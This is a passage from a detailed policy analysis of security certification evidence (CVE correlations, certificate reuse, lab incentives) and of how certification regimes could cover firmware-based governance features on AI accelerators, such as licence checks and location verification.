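If evaluation works, products that passed a harder evaluation should have fewer and milder flaws. The researchers tested this with Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 (the higher the evaluation level, the fewer or milder the flaws) through 0 (no link) to +1. They counted only flaws that became public while the certificate was valid.

| What the evaluation graded | Link with number of CVEs | Link with average severity |
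|---|---|---|
| Overall Evaluation Assurance Level | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Search for vulnerabilities (AVA_VAN) | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Scope of the vendor's control over versions and files | −0.07 | −0.35 |
| Vendor's procedures for handling flaws after release | +0.06 | +0.14 |

Products at higher levels had almost as many known flaws as the others, but their flaws were less severe. The lower severity is the better argument for certification, since one flaw that leaks a signing key matters more than ten that crash a settings page. But the correlation is modest, at −0.28, and accounts for about 8% of the variation in ranks. Severity can be averaged only for products with at least one flaw, which appears to be roughly 200 products, judging from the published p-values.

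The milder flaws may have another explanation. Severity scores are lower when an attacker needs physical access or an existing account, so flaws in a specialised device that isn't exposed to the internet will tend to score lower than flaws in a web server, however carefully either was tested. If vendors of such devices also choose higher evaluation levels, the correlation would appear even if evaluation had no effect. The researchers report simple correlations without adjusting for this.

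The results have also changed between versions of the study. In 2022, Janovsky found that products with higher test coverage had slightly more flaws (+0.14), but the 2023 figure is −0.03. He described some of his 2022 numbers as "sketchy".

The last two rows of the table are the most relevant to whether to certify a version or a process, because both show grades for how the vendor works. Control over versions and files was as strongly linked with mild flaws as the laboratory's own search for vulnerabilities was. These figures are therefore no reason to think that testing the product matters more than auditing the vendor.

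The flaw-handling row seems to show the opposite relationship, since vendors with better procedures had slightly more CVEs. The researchers tested only for negative links, but their p-value implies that chance would produce a positive link this strong less than 1% of the time. The most likely reason is that vendors with a working address for flaw reports receive more of them and publish what they fix. If so, an authority that judged vendors by their number of CVEs would penalize those with the best procedures. It would be fairer to judge vendors by how quickly they fix flaws.

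### How often vendors renew or update a certificate

No direct count exists of how often vendors certify new versions, but many certificates name the earlier certificate they replace. In *Chain of trust*, Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) searched the documents of 5,394 products for such references. They found them for 22% of smartcards, 11% of related devices such as signature products, and under 4% of all other products.

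Some renewals don't mention the old certificate, so the true rates are higher. But vendors have good reason to mention it, because that lets them reuse the earlier evaluation. The low figure for other products therefore suggests that most vendors certify a version once and don't seek another certificate. This supports the complaint in ISO's draft on patch management that developers mostly avoid certifying their updates.

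Certification bodies publish maintenance reports for minor changes, and sec-certs collects these separately. Nobody appears to have published a rate from them. Since February 2024, the project's list of software bugs, *Issues*, has included a bug report that some maintenance reports are missing.

For the 2023 study, researchers found and read 25 maintenance updates for products in which a flaw had become public since certification. One only changed the manual, to make sure that a vulnerable feature stayed switched off. According to several, the flaws lay outside the target of evaluation, but the reasons appeared only in the vendor's confidential impact analysis.

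Either outcome may be right, but outsiders can't check the reasoning. The researchers propose publishing the impact analysis and listing every CVE considered.

### How a flaw in one certified part spreads

The 2024 study is mainly about products that use other certified products. It found 2,712 references between certificates. The researchers labelled 400 by hand as either the reuse of a part or a mention of an earlier version, then trained a program to label the rest, with an error rate of about 10%.

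About 62% of smartcards reuse part of another certified product, compared with under 3% of products unrelated to smartcards. On average, a smartcard depends on nearly two others, counting parts within parts. The dependence is also concentrated. An Infineon chip with the ROCA flaw had the most dependants, 77 in all. The ten most used chips between them affected 196 other products, and by November 2023 they were behind 23% of all valid smartcards. (The paper's summary claims more than 10% of all certified products, but the detailed figures are for smartcards only.)

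To estimate how far a flaw could spread, Janovsky and colleagues traced references to the most used chip in each of 14 clusters of linked products. In 69% of these references, the newer product contained the entire older one. On average, a serious flaw in the most used chip could have reached 70% of its cluster. The estimate excludes the largest cluster, where a flaw would do the most damage, because its 707 products were too many to check by hand.

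Chips that more products depend on also tended to have higher evaluation levels (a correlation of 0.23). Card makers presumably choose the chips with the best certificates, so a laboratory's mistake about a highly rated chip is likely to affect more products than a mistake about a lower-rated one.

After a chip's certificate lapses, active products continue to depend on it for more than a year on average. The German and Dutch schemes require a new evaluation every 18 months for the oldest part of a composite product. Dutch certificates broke this rule in 1% of cases and German ones in 23%, unless some of the renewed evaluations went unpublished.

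These findings support both sides of the argument. Binding each certificate to exact versions slows repairs, because replacing a flawed chip normally means evaluating the card again. But a flaw can be traced only because the certificates give exact names. Starting from the 16 certificates that the program matched to ROCA, the researchers found 119 more that referred to them. A scheme that certified the vendor's process would lose this ability to trace flaws unless it still required a public list of the parts in each release.

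Even a notice that names exact products can miss others that are affected. In June 2017 a memo to EU governments about ROCA named two affected card products. References from those products lead to more than a hundred others, but not to Estonia's identity card, which used a different chip with the same software library. Somebody had to realise that the library was the common factor. According to the 2023 study, Estonia's government did not learn until September that its cards were affected.

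The references miss links created by shared uncertified software. Ukrop and Peňáz (2025), in *The use of OpenSSL in Common Criteria and FIPS 140 certifications*, found the OpenSSL encryption library named in 17% of Common Criteria certificates, and in more than 35% of those for operating systems and network equipment. Some documents mention OpenSSL even though the product doesn't use it, but products that look independent in the 2024 study may still share a great deal of code.

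### Laboratories that vendors choose and pay

An older explanation for flaws in certified products is economic. *Certification and Evaluation* (Anderson and Fuloria, about 2009) compares testing laboratories to competing exam boards, from which schools pick the easiest exam. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) adds that vendors will prefer a laboratory that asks fewer questions or works faster, and that laboratories with high standards complained of losing business.

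The people who run the schemes reply that a laboratory can lose its licence and that a government body reviews its reports. Murdoch and his co-authors accept that both safeguards help, but they knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence. Withdrawing a licence also casts doubt on every certificate based on that laboratory's work, so the authority has a reason not to do it.

Government review may matter more than the threat of losing a licence. Murdoch and colleagues could tap a British payment terminal with little more than a paperclip, even though a licensed laboratory had evaluated it. No authority had reviewed the evaluation, and the public couldn't find out which laboratory had done it. The critics' example therefore comes from a case without the main safeguard. EUCC adds to that safeguard with yearly sampling and outside assessments of certification bodies.

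Taking vendors' money out of the system has a drawback too. Under the US scheme that preceded the Common Criteria, government engineers evaluated products themselves. According to Anderson and Fuloria, this often took two to three years, and certified products were always well behind the market.

Process certification wouldn't remove the conflict of interest, because the vendor would presumably pay the auditor as well. Anderson and Fuloria nonetheless want certifiers to examine how a vendor receives flaw reports, tests new releases and helps customers install them, since the Common Criteria work poorly for products that change every month. They also complain that certifiers too often check whether developers followed a method and completed the right checklists. These two positions are compatible if the audit looks at results. Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* includes failure rates,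 bug reports and breach reports among the evidence for assurance.

Researchers could use certificate records to test the economic argument. The documents often name the laboratory, so researchers could compare how many flaws later turned up in the products each laboratory had passed. They would have to allow for specialisation, since products passed by a laboratory that tests mostly operating systems will have more CVEs than those passed by one that tests card readers.

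### What the records can't settle

Researchers look hardest at popular products, such as widely used operating systems, because finding a flaw in one brings attention and sometimes money. The same flaw in a little-known firewall may never be found, so a low CVE count can mean either good engineering or a lack of interest among researchers.

Some of the flaws in the 2023 study may also lie outside what the laboratory examined. For example, one network camera's certificate assumed that nobody could connect a malicious device to its network, but the program would still count a network flaw against that certificate. The researchers defend this by saying that a buyer expects the certificate to cover the whole camera. That is reasonable, but counting such flaws makes the figures a poor measure of how well laboratories do their work.

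The main limitation is that certificate records include no uncertified products for comparison. Moore's *Economics* describes such a comparison for websites. The researcher Ben Edelman found that 5.4% of websites with the TRUSTe privacy seal distributed spam or malware, compared with 2.5% of all websites. He could do this because one service had rated sites with and without the seal. Nobody has compared certified and uncertified security chips in the same way. A practical substitute would be to compare certified and uncertified versions of the same vendor's product, such as Yubico's FIPS keys and its ordinary ones.

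The studies also don't measure whether certified products get repairs sooner. The published code in sec-certs' *Vulnerability analysis* loads both CVEs and maintenance updates, so someone could use it to calculate the time from a flaw's publication to the certification of a repaired version. Separating delays by the vendor from delays by the authority would also require the patch's release date, which would have to come from the vendor's advisories.

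## How often AI chip firmware changes, and what governance features would add

Most of the certified products described so far, such as identity cards and security keys, rarely get firmware updates, and some never do. But makers of AI accelerators, the processors that train and run large AI models, revise several layers of firmware while the chips are in use. Several researchers also want these chips to have governance features that would let a government check where a chip is or limit what its owner does with it.

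Governance features would make the chip's owner a possible attacker. A bank wants its KV-7 payment cards to resist thieves, so it installs patches and locks the server room. But the owner of a smuggled accelerator wants the governance feature to fail, can keep the chip in its own building for years, and may prefer old firmware because of the flaws in it.

### The proposed features

Location verification uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. Suppose a trusted server sends a random number to the TR-5, a hypothetical AI accelerator, which signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than about 300 km per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem nearer without extracting the key and putting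 it in a device close to the server.

Another proposal is a licence that expires. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design for Offline Licensing*, describes firmware that disables a chip unless it holds an up-to-date licence from a regulator. The vendor could add this to existing chips through a firmware update if they have three common security features:

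- The chip must verify firmware signatures, or the owner could install a version without the licence check.
- It must have rollback protection, or the owner could reinstall firmware from before the check existed.
- It must have secure memory that keeps its contents without power, or the owner could restore an old record of how much licensed use was left.

Petrie concluded from public documentation that NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI accelerator, already had all three. He accepted that an owner could still attack the hardware physically, but thought this might be expensive and hard to do reliably on thousands of chips.

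Licences would also give a regulator some control over patching. If the TR-5 needed a new licence every 90 days, the regulator could refuse to renew it until the chip attested that it was running repaired firmware. The owner could then run the chip unpatched for at most 90 days. This wouldn't work if the flaw let the owner skip the licence check, and owners would have the most reason to leave that kind of flaw unpatched.

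RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp et al., 2024) examined licensing and a networking limit called the "fixed set", which would let a chip communicate at high speed only with a preset group of other chips. A buyer then couldn't combine many small purchases into one large training cluster. The limit depends on whichever firmware controls the chip's connections.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024), a report from the think tank CNAS, argued that leading chips already have much of the functionality needed for governance, but that vendors would have to harden it before governments could rely on it against an owner determined to defeat it.

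*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious design, in which a separate "guarantee processor" would monitor how the owner uses the accelerator and a tamper-resistant enclosure would protect both. The chip could prove facts about a workload, for example that a training run stayed below an agreed size, without revealing the model or the data. The system is meant to be open source and updateable because the rules it enforces may change, so a certificate for one version would be expected to go out of date.

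These proposals mainly cover whether the features can be built and how hard they would be to defeat. They largely leave open who would certify the features and how a certificate would stay valid through updates.

### What companies and governments have done

In December 2025 NVIDIA described optional software that lets data-centre operators monitor their GPUs, the most common type of AI accelerator. Reuters reported that the software could estimate which country a chip was in from the delay in its communication with NVIDIA's servers. NVIDIA said that customers install the software themselves and that it can't control a chip remotely. The software is therefore useful to an honest company looking for missing equipment, but a smuggler wouldn't install it.

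As introduced in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would give the US Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require location verification on advanced AI chips before export. Exporters would have to report credible information that a chip had been diverted or tampered with, and the government would study further mechanisms. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill, and members of both parties introduced a companion bill in the House.

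The bill as introduced didn't require a CMVP or Common Criteria certificate. Requiring one within 180 days would hardly have been practical, because testing and review take too long even without a queue. Bills often change in committee, so the current text may differ.

A Commerce Department rule of January 2026 required exporters to have an independent US laboratory test chips such as NVIDIA's H200 before selling them to China. The tests were meant to confirm that the chips' performance was within the permitted limits, which a laboratory can do without looking for flaws in the firmware.

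Buyers may want certification more than regulators do. In July 2025 Chinese authorities summoned NVIDIA over suspected security risks in its H20 chip, and NVIDIA replied publicly that its chips had no back doors or kill switches. A foreign buyer can't easily check that claim. A laboratory report on a location feature, published with the firmware's hash, would at least show what the laboratory had examined.

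### Which firmware a governance feature depends on

An accelerator's firmware consists of several programs with different jobs. Of the features NVIDIA already sells, confidential computing is the closest to a governance feature. It protects a customer's data from the server's operator and uses attestation to show that the protection is on. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists the combinations of GPU, start-up firmware, driver and operating mode that support confidential computing.

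A virtual machine with one H100 depends on several components, only some of which NVIDIA controls. NVIDIA's *580trd1 trusted computing solutions release notes* list these requirements: release 1.8.0 or later of the firmware for Hopper (the H100's generation), a recent Linux kernel on the server, Ubuntu 24.04 inside the virtual machine, and version 2.5.0 or later of the program that checks the GPU's attestation report.

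A governance feature would need fewer parts, because it can't rely on anything the owner controls.

| Layer | Its job | Public evidence of change | Governance features that depend on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security processor | Checks firmware signatures, blocks rollback, protects the signing key | Little; some of its code is permanent | All of them |
| Start-up firmware (VBIOS) | Starts and configures the GPU | Changes with some Hopper firmware releases | Limits on speed or networking; attestation must report its version |
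| Firmware loaded by the driver | Manages the GPU while it runs | Can change with any driver release | Limits on use, workload attestation |
| Management controller | Monitors the board and helps to install updates | Part of the Hopper firmware releases | Delivery of licences and patches |
| Host driver | Lets the server's software use the GPU | Four NVIDIA security bulletins in 2025, plus routine releases | None, if the design is sound |

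The fourth column describes a sensible design, not an existing product. If the licence check were in the host driver, the owner could bypass it by running a modified driver. If it were in the security processor, the owner would have to break the chip's signature checks or find a flaw in the licence check.

NVIDIA's driver package contains the firmware for a processor inside the GPU, so a driver update can change code that runs on the chip. If the governance feature, the fixed-set limit, were in that firmware, an ordinary driver release could change the limit.

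A flaw in a less important layer can matter too. In early 2025 NVIDIA disclosed a serious flaw in the management controller of its eight-GPU Hopper boards. An attacker with administrator access to the server's own management controller could use the flaw to gain the same access to the board's. The same bulletin covered a milder flaw in the GPU's start-up firmware. The controller flaw might let an owner block the delivery of patches, but it shouldn't let the owner forge a licence if the GPU checks the signature itself.

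### How often the firmware changes

NVIDIA published four security bulletins for its GPU display drivers in 2025, in January, April, July and October. They cover the data-centre drivers as well as those for ordinary PCs. At that pace, 20 would appear during a five-year CMVP certificate. Counting bulletins understates how often the drivers change, since NVIDIA also releases drivers between bulletins to fix ordinary bugs or support new hardware.

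One driver branch serves many chips. NVIDIA's *Version 580.126.16(Linux)* lists support for data-centre GPUs from the Ampere generation, launched in 2020, to the recent Blackwell generation. A fix for Blackwell can therefore lead to a new driver for the H100, even if nobody has found a problem with the H100.

Hopper's firmware also changes, and NVIDIA names releases 1.6.0, 1.7.0, 1.7.1 and 1.8.0. Each release bundles firmware for a whole board, so a new version number doesn't prove that every component changed. But the security processor's code may arrive in the same download as a routine fix, so someone has to check which parts changed.

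The update from 1.6.0 to 1.7.0 is an example of an ordinary fix that affects a security function. With the older release, a GPU in Protected PCIe mode, one of the confidential computing modes, might disappear from the server's internal connection during start-up. This was a reliability problem and involved no attacker, but if a certificate covered that mode, a laboratory would probably still need to look at the fix.

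AMD's firmware changes are harder to count. AMD generally covers its Instinct data-centre accelerators and its Radeon graphics cards in the same security bulletins, so anyone counting has to match each flaw to the products it affects. It also distributes firmware and drivers through different channels. A fair comparison with NVIDIA would count only the changes that reach an Instinct chip, rather than all of AMD's bulletins.

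On this evidence, four security updates a year is a reasonable minimum estimate for an accelerator's whole software stack. The part a governance feature needs probably changes less often, but the public version numbers don't separate it from the rest. A vendor could easily fix this by publishing a separate version number and hash for the security processor's firmware, and stating with each release whether they have changed.

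### Which accelerators have certificates

NVIDIA's H100 received its FIPS 140-3 certificate nearly four years after the chip began shipping. Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* reports the certificate as number 5446, at Level 2, and NIST dates it 28 July 2026.

Much of that time passed before the CMVP received the report. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* shows that the H100 joined the list of modules under test on 22 February 2024, about 29 months before its certificate. The same snapshot includes a module added on 17 July 2025, so the H100 was still with its laboratory then, after at least 16 months of testing. The CMVP stage can therefore have taken little more than a year, and the US backlog explains at most two-fifths of the 29 months.

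As of 1 December 2026, NVIDIA's newer accelerators seem to have no certificate. In mid-November, the H100 was NVIDIA's only entry among the active modules that NIST had certified since late August 2024, although three entries had no vendor's name. Two weeks later, NIST's lists of modules under test and in process named no NVIDIA modules. The lists leave ten modules unnamed, however, and a Blackwell GPU could be one of them.

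sec-certs does show one recent NVIDIA submission in the queue, the "Vera PSC Cryptographic Module". It arrived on 21 August 2026, waited 22 days for a reviewer and was still in review on 6 November. Vera is NVIDIA's new server processor, and PSC, or Platform Security Controller, is NVIDIA's name for the embedded security engine in some of its devices. By 30 November the module had left the public list. It may have received a certificate in the second half of the month, or NVIDIA may have withdrawn it or hidden its name.

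The names suggest that NVIDIA has changed its approach. It certified the H100 as a whole GPU but submitted only Vera's security engine. A smaller module should give NVIDIA fewer reasons to return to the laboratory, since changes outside it wouldn't alter the certified firmware.

AMD already works this way. NIST has eight active certificates from the same period for the security processor inside AMD chips, listed by code name. Some are for two generations of server processor, "Genoa" and "Turin", and the rest are for desktop, laptop or workstation processors. None names an Instinct accelerator. An Instinct chip may contain a similar security processor, but the certificate for one chip's version doesn't cover another's.

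AMD's server processors also give some idea of how long it takes to certify a smaller module. AMD launched Genoa in November 2022 and received its certificate 26 months later, in January 2025. Turin, launched in October 2024, took 12 months. The H100 took nearly four years, but two cases can't show whether the smaller boundary made the difference. AMD may just have submitted its modules earlier.

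The only AMD module under test in late November was the Versal ACAP, a programmable chip that NIST has listed since August 2025. Versal chips can run AI software, but they aren't the accelerators companies use to train large models.

There is no well-known case of a Common Criteria certificate for a data-centre AI accelerator, but a vendor could apply for one under EUCC and include a location or licence feature among its claims. The CMVP tests only against FIPS 140-3 and doesn't let vendors add such claims, so the H100's certificate would provide no evidence that a licence check worked, even if NVIDIA added one to the certified firmware.

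Level 2 also offers little protection against an owner who wants to attack the chip. Its seals and coatings help only if somebody inspects the chip, and a distant regulator would not see signs of tampering. Level 3's key-erasing circuits would suit a governance feature better, but they might be expensive to add to a large, hot processor that technicians have to service.

### Comparing the certified version with the shipped one

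An owner may not be able to have both a certified H100 and the newest security features. NVIDIA requires Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later for the confidential computing setup described above. According to NVIDIA, an owner who uses these features with 1.8.0 or later can't return to 1.7.1 or earlier.

This is not a problem if certificate 5446 covers 1.8.0. If it covers only an earlier release, an owner who has installed 1.8.0 is running uncertified firmware and has no supported way to go back. The certificate's public entry should show which releases it covers, but Corsec's announcement gives only the model and the level.

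A mismatch is plausible because testing began in February 2024 and a laboratory needs a fixed version to test. NVIDIA could have submitted newer firmware while the module waited for a reviewer, as the CMVP allows, but each change would have meant more work for the laboratory. Even if the versions matched in July 2026, the next firmware release would have created a mismatch.

NVIDIA also has its own way to withdraw approval from a release. The checking program compares a GPU's attestation report with a signed reference file for its firmware, and NVIDIA publishes a status for each file. One status is "CERTHOLD", and in revocation lists for web certificates, a hold is a temporary loss of validity. If NVIDIA uses the word in the same sense, customers' software could reject a doubtful release long before the CMVP changed its public entry, although NVIDIA, like Intel, would be judging its own products.

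Firmware versions also differ between chip models, which matters for export controls. NVIDIA made the H800 and later the H20 for the Chinese market, with reduced capabilities to comply with US rules. In NVIDIA's release notes, the H100 and H200 share one minimum version of the start-up firmware, while the H20 and H800 each have their own. Certificate 5446 is for the "H100 Tensor Core GPU", so it probably covers neither export model. Those are the chips on which a government would most want a location check, and they would need at least their own revalidation, with a separate one after each relevant update.

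## How each approach would work for AI chip governance features

An AI accelerator with quarterly firmware releases can spend its whole working life uncertified, even if the vendor submits every release for review. Let r be the months between releases that need review, and let L be the certification lag, the months from a release to its certification. A device that always runs the newest release is uncertified for the first L months after each release, so it is certified for a share 1 − L/r of the time. If L exceeds r, the device is never certified, because each release comes out before the previous one is certified. The newest certified release is then about L/r releases behind.

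| Months between releases that need review (r) | Lag in months (L) | Share of time certified | Newest certified release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24 | 0% | Eight behind |
| 3 | 6 | 0% | Two behind |
| 3 | 0.5 | 83% | One behind for two weeks each quarter |
| 12 | 2 | 83% | One behind for two months each year |
| 36 | 6 | 83% | One behind for six months in every three years |

These inputs are illustrative. Three months is about the interval between NVIDIA's driver security bulletins in 2025, and a vendor can reasonably hope for six months now that the CMVP's queue is shorter. One module spent 11 months on the CMVP's list, according to sec-certs' *Intel FNIC Control Plane Cryptographic Module*. With that lag, the newest certified version would be three or four releases behind, not counting the laboratory's time.

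The model assumes that r and L never change, that the vendor submits each release on the day it comes out, and that several reviews can run at once. The last assumption is optimistic, because the CMVP doesn't let a vendor file a revalidation on top of one still in the queue. If the vendor instead waits for each certificate and then submits its newest release, with r = 3 and L = 24, the certified release is eight releases behind when it gets its certificate and 15 behind just before its successor replaces it.

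L may also grow as vendors submit more, though AI chips alone are unlikely to overwhelm the CMVP. Twenty accelerator models with four releases each per year would produce 80 submissions a year, less than two months of the CMVP's output at its late-2026 rate.

An owner who installs only certified firmware gets every fix L months late. If every release fixes a flaw, L/r is also the share of time that this owner runs firmware with a known flaw, rising to all of the time once L reaches r.

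Each approach to certification changes one of these numbers. Graded review raises r, because small changes no longer need a laboratory. Quick review of each release lowers L. Certifying the vendor's process nominally reduces L to zero, because each release counts as certified from its first day, but the certificate is then weaker evidence about that release.

### One licence check and one urgent patch

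Suppose the hypothetical TR-5 accelerator runs only with a licence from a regulator. Each licence covers 90 days of running time. The chip's security processor counts this time and saves the count once an hour. A researcher finds that in firmware 5.1, cutting the power after 59 minutes leaves those minutes uncounted, so an owner who does this repeatedly can run the chip indefinitely on one licence. Within a week the vendor writes firmware 5.2, which deducts each hour in advance.

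| Approach | Who may ship 5.2, and when | Status of 5.2 at first | What the regulator can rely on meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version-bound certification | The vendor, at once | Uncertified until revalidation | Attestation of the version, and the vendor's account of the fix |
| Graded changes, ordinary route | The vendor, at once | Outside the certificate until re-evaluation | The same |
| Graded changes, approved patch procedure | The vendor, at once if the flaw is critical | Probably outside the certificate until re-evaluation | A laboratory's earlier check of how the vendor makes patches |
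| Process certification | The vendor, at once | Certified | The last audit of the vendor |
| Release review | The vendor, at once, unless the regulator wants the review first | Unreviewed for perhaps two weeks | The vendor's account, then a reviewer's signed report on that exact firmware |

The vendor can ship at once under every approach, so they differ mainly in which firmware the regulator accepts during the review.

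That matters more here than it does for a bank, because some TR-5 owners would rather keep the flaw. NIST advises agencies to patch first and validate afterwards, on the assumption that they want the patch. If the regulator accepts only certified firmware, an owner who stays on 5.1 can run without limit and still comply, while one who installs 5.2 breaks the rule until the review ends.

The CMVP's CVE route would normally remove 5.1 from the certificate at the end of the review, but it might not apply to a miscounted licence. NIST defines a security-relevant CVE as one that affects how the module meets the objectives and requirements of FIPS 140-3, which is a cryptography standard. If the CVE route doesn't apply, the vendor could use the route for changes that aren't security-relevant, and 5.1 could stay validated. The laboratory can ask the CMVP to confirm its analysis before it submits,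 so the vendor would know early. A US scheme for governance features would still need its own requirements that define a licence bypass as a security flaw.

Under EUCC, fixing the licence bypass would be a major change if the certificate covered the licence check. According to the text on the legal website Lexaris, Annex IV covers patches under an assessed process only "if included in the certification", so the vendor has to plan for urgent patches in advance. The vendor would also have to persuade the certification body that the flaw has critical effects on security. The bypass is critical for the regulator, but it exposes none of the owner's data.

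A regulator should also read the assumptions in the certification report. The European Commission requires the report to describe relevant threats that the evaluated functions don't counter. If the report assumes an honest operator in a locked room, the evaluators never tested the product against its operator, who is the person most likely to attack a governance feature. The certificate could then be valid but of no use for export control.

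Process certification gives the fastest answer but relies most on the vendor. The licence restrains the vendor's own customers, and some of them may complain about it. If the vendor released firmware that quietly weakened the check, that release would count as certified too. Release review suits this case better, because the reviewer compares 5.1 with 5.2 and signs a report naming the hash of 5.2. If the review takes two weeks and the vendor releases firmware every quarter, the newest release is certified 83% of the time, provided the reviewer keeps up.

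The regulator could also accept 5.2 provisionally on a laboratory's word. The CMVP's interim validations are a precedent. According to NIST, the CMVP relies more on the laboratory's submission for these and does less checking itself. Interim validations last two years, but provisional acceptance of an urgent patch might need to last only 60 days, with a full review to follow.

### A small core with its own certificate

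The TR-5's designers could also reduce the conflict by putting the governance feature in a small core, isolated from the rest of the chip, and certifying only that core. The core would hold the signing key, the record of licence use, the rollback counter and the code that decides whether the chip may run. The vendor could then change the other firmware every quarter without touching the certified part. If the core needs review every three years and certification lags by six months, its newest version is certified 83% of the time. With the same lag, the newest version of the full firmware would never be certified, because each version would be replaced within a quarter.

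Vendors are already drawing smaller boundaries for their cryptographic certificates, as NVIDIA did with its Vera processor and AMD with its security processors. A governance core would need stronger isolation, because the owner may control everything around it:

- No code outside the core can read or change its memory, keys or program, even if the vendor signed that code.
- Only the core can install new core firmware, so a routine driver release can't alter it.
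- The core controls the computing units directly, for instance through a wire that keeps them switched off until the core releases them. If it merely sent a request to the main firmware, an owner who had compromised that firmware could ignore the request.
- The core gathers its own evidence. It counts running time on its own clock and computes the digest of the main firmware itself.
- Cutting the core off doesn't help the owner. If no new licence arrives, the old one runs out.

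The licence check and the location check fit inside such a core. A limit on which chips may communicate at high speed is harder to fit, because it depends on the firmware that runs the connections. A limit on the size of a training run is harder still, because the core would have to observe the workload itself or rely on code outside the core for a description.

#### Sub-chip modules

The CMVP has rules for a security block inside a larger chip, which it calls a sub-chip cryptographic subsystem. Suppose the vendor certifies the TR-5's core and wants to reuse it in the next model, the TR-6. NIST describes a "port sub-chip" route in which the laboratory confirms that nothing security-relevant in the block has changed and runs the full regression tests on the manufactured chip, so testing can't finish until the TR-6 has been made. The vendor may change code only where the new chip requires it,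 so it can't include unrelated bug fixes.

The TR-6 gets a new certificate with the same end date as the TR-5's. If the TR-5's certificate runs from 2027 to 2032 and the port finishes in 2030, the TR-6 starts with two years left. This route is also available only while the original certificate is active.

Since February 2026, NIST has allowed one certificate to cover several sub-chip subsystems if they meet the usual conditions for sharing a certificate, such as having identical services and self-tests. A vendor might therefore be able to cover a chip and its export version, such as the H20, with one certificate. If the models had separate certificates, a flaw in their shared core would require a separate revalidation for each.

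One of the rules for ported blocks works badly for governance. The new certificate lists the version of the non-security firmware in the rest of the chip, where applicable. If the TR-6's certificate includes that entry, each quarterly release will have a version that isn't on the certificate, and the separate core will lose some of its benefit. A regulator should ask the vendor to leave that firmware off the certificate, if the CMVP agrees.

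Under the other rule, NIST requires the laboratory to address physical security only at Level 1 for the new chip. That may be enough in a guarded data centre, but a smuggler has plenty of time to open the chip. A regulator would probably want a higher level and the extra testing it requires.

#### Composite evaluation

Composite evaluation under EUCC works in layers. One laboratory evaluates the core's hardware and permanent start-up code. Another evaluates the licence program that runs on them, using a technical report written for the purpose, and doesn't repeat the hardware tests. The hardware evaluation stays valid if the licence program later changes. The European Commission lists documents on composite evaluation for both the old and new editions of the Common Criteria. It also recommends a protection profile called "Secure Sub-System in System-on-Chip", listed with the profiles for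 smartcards and similar devices. A vendor of a governance core could build on these documents and this profile, but would have to add claims about licences or location.

A composite evaluation's main advantage over the CMVP route is that it can include the connection between the parts. The TR-5's laboratory could check that the wire from the core switches off the computing units. CMVP validation doesn't cover that connection, which is where the Minerva flaw arose.

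Layers also add laboratory evaluations. If EUCC certification bodies kept the German and Dutch rule of a new evaluation every 18 months, a core whose code changed every three years would need evaluation twice as often as the changes alone required.

### How the isolation can fail

The certified core still shares a piece of silicon with everything else. Accelerators constantly change their voltage and clock speed to save power, usually under the control of ordinary firmware. A flaw in that firmware could let the owner briefly lower the voltage while the core is checking a licence signature. The core may then skip an instruction and accept a forged licence, even if its own code has no errors. Designers can give the core its own power supply or a circuit that detects such dips, but a laboratory that tests the core alone may never try the attack.

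The random-number source is another shared part. According to NIST, a ported block may not need its own entropy validation if it gets its randomness from outside. If the random numbers were predictable, as in Yubico's FIPS keys, an owner might recover the core's signing key and defeat the location check. The random-number source should therefore be inside the certified boundary.

The update loader, the program that accepts new firmware, may be the weakest point. In April 2026, NIST clarified that firmware loading can replace all of a module's firmware, so whoever gets past the loader controls the whole core. If one start-up loader serves the entire chip and runs before the core, a flaw in it lets the owner install a false core that reports the digest of the real one. Attestation wouldn't reveal the swap, because the false core would write the report. If the loader is in permanent memory,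 the vendor can't repair it.

A loader inside the core, with its own signature check, removes the core's dependence on the main loader, but it also makes the core larger and adds another program whose flaws need urgent patches. The separate core makes urgent patches less frequent, but the regulator still waits L months for the certificate on each one, regardless of r.

### Should chips in use stop when a certificate is suspended?

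Suppose the certification body responds to the licence flaw by suspending the TR-5's certificate for 42 days, the longest first suspension EUCC allows. Suspension alone does not affect devices already in service. But a regulator that issues licences has more power than a certification body. It could let the chips keep running, switch off the governance feature but let the chips keep computing, or stop the chips.

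Stopping 100,000 TR-5 chips for 42 days would cost their owners about $200 million if each chip earns $2 an hour. If 1% of the chips belong to owners who would exploit the flaw, honest owners would bear nearly all of that cost. If the chips kept running instead, at 10^15 operations a second each, the dishonest owners' 1,000 chips could perform at most 3.6 × 10^24 operations in that time, about a third of the 10^25 at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities. The inputs are invented, but they suggest that a short suspension limits dishonest owners only modestly, at a high cost to honest ones.

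The stop order has a worse problem in this case because it works through the licence check. An owner who already cuts the power every 59 minutes never runs out of licence, so the order would stop only the chips of owners who aren't exploiting the flaw. A stop order makes sense only if the flaw is somewhere else, for example in the location check, and the stopping mechanism still works.

The case for stopping chips is strongest when a flaw leaks their signing keys, because each day of delay lets owners copy more keys and no patch can recall the copies. Owners with something to hide also have no reason of their own to patch, so the threat of having their chips stopped may be the only thing that persuades them. But this would let a foreign authority stop a country's chips, which is what Chinese officials suspected about the H20 when they questioned NVIDIA in 2025. Anyone who stole the regulator's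 key could also stop every chip at once.

When a flaw is hard to exploit, it is better to let chips keep running after their certificate is suspended. A certification body might suspend a certificate over an attack that few owners could carry out. If suspension shut down data centres, certification bodies would hesitate to suspend certificates and vendors would hesitate to report flaws. The regulator can still limit the risk while the chips run, for example by inspecting the largest sites.

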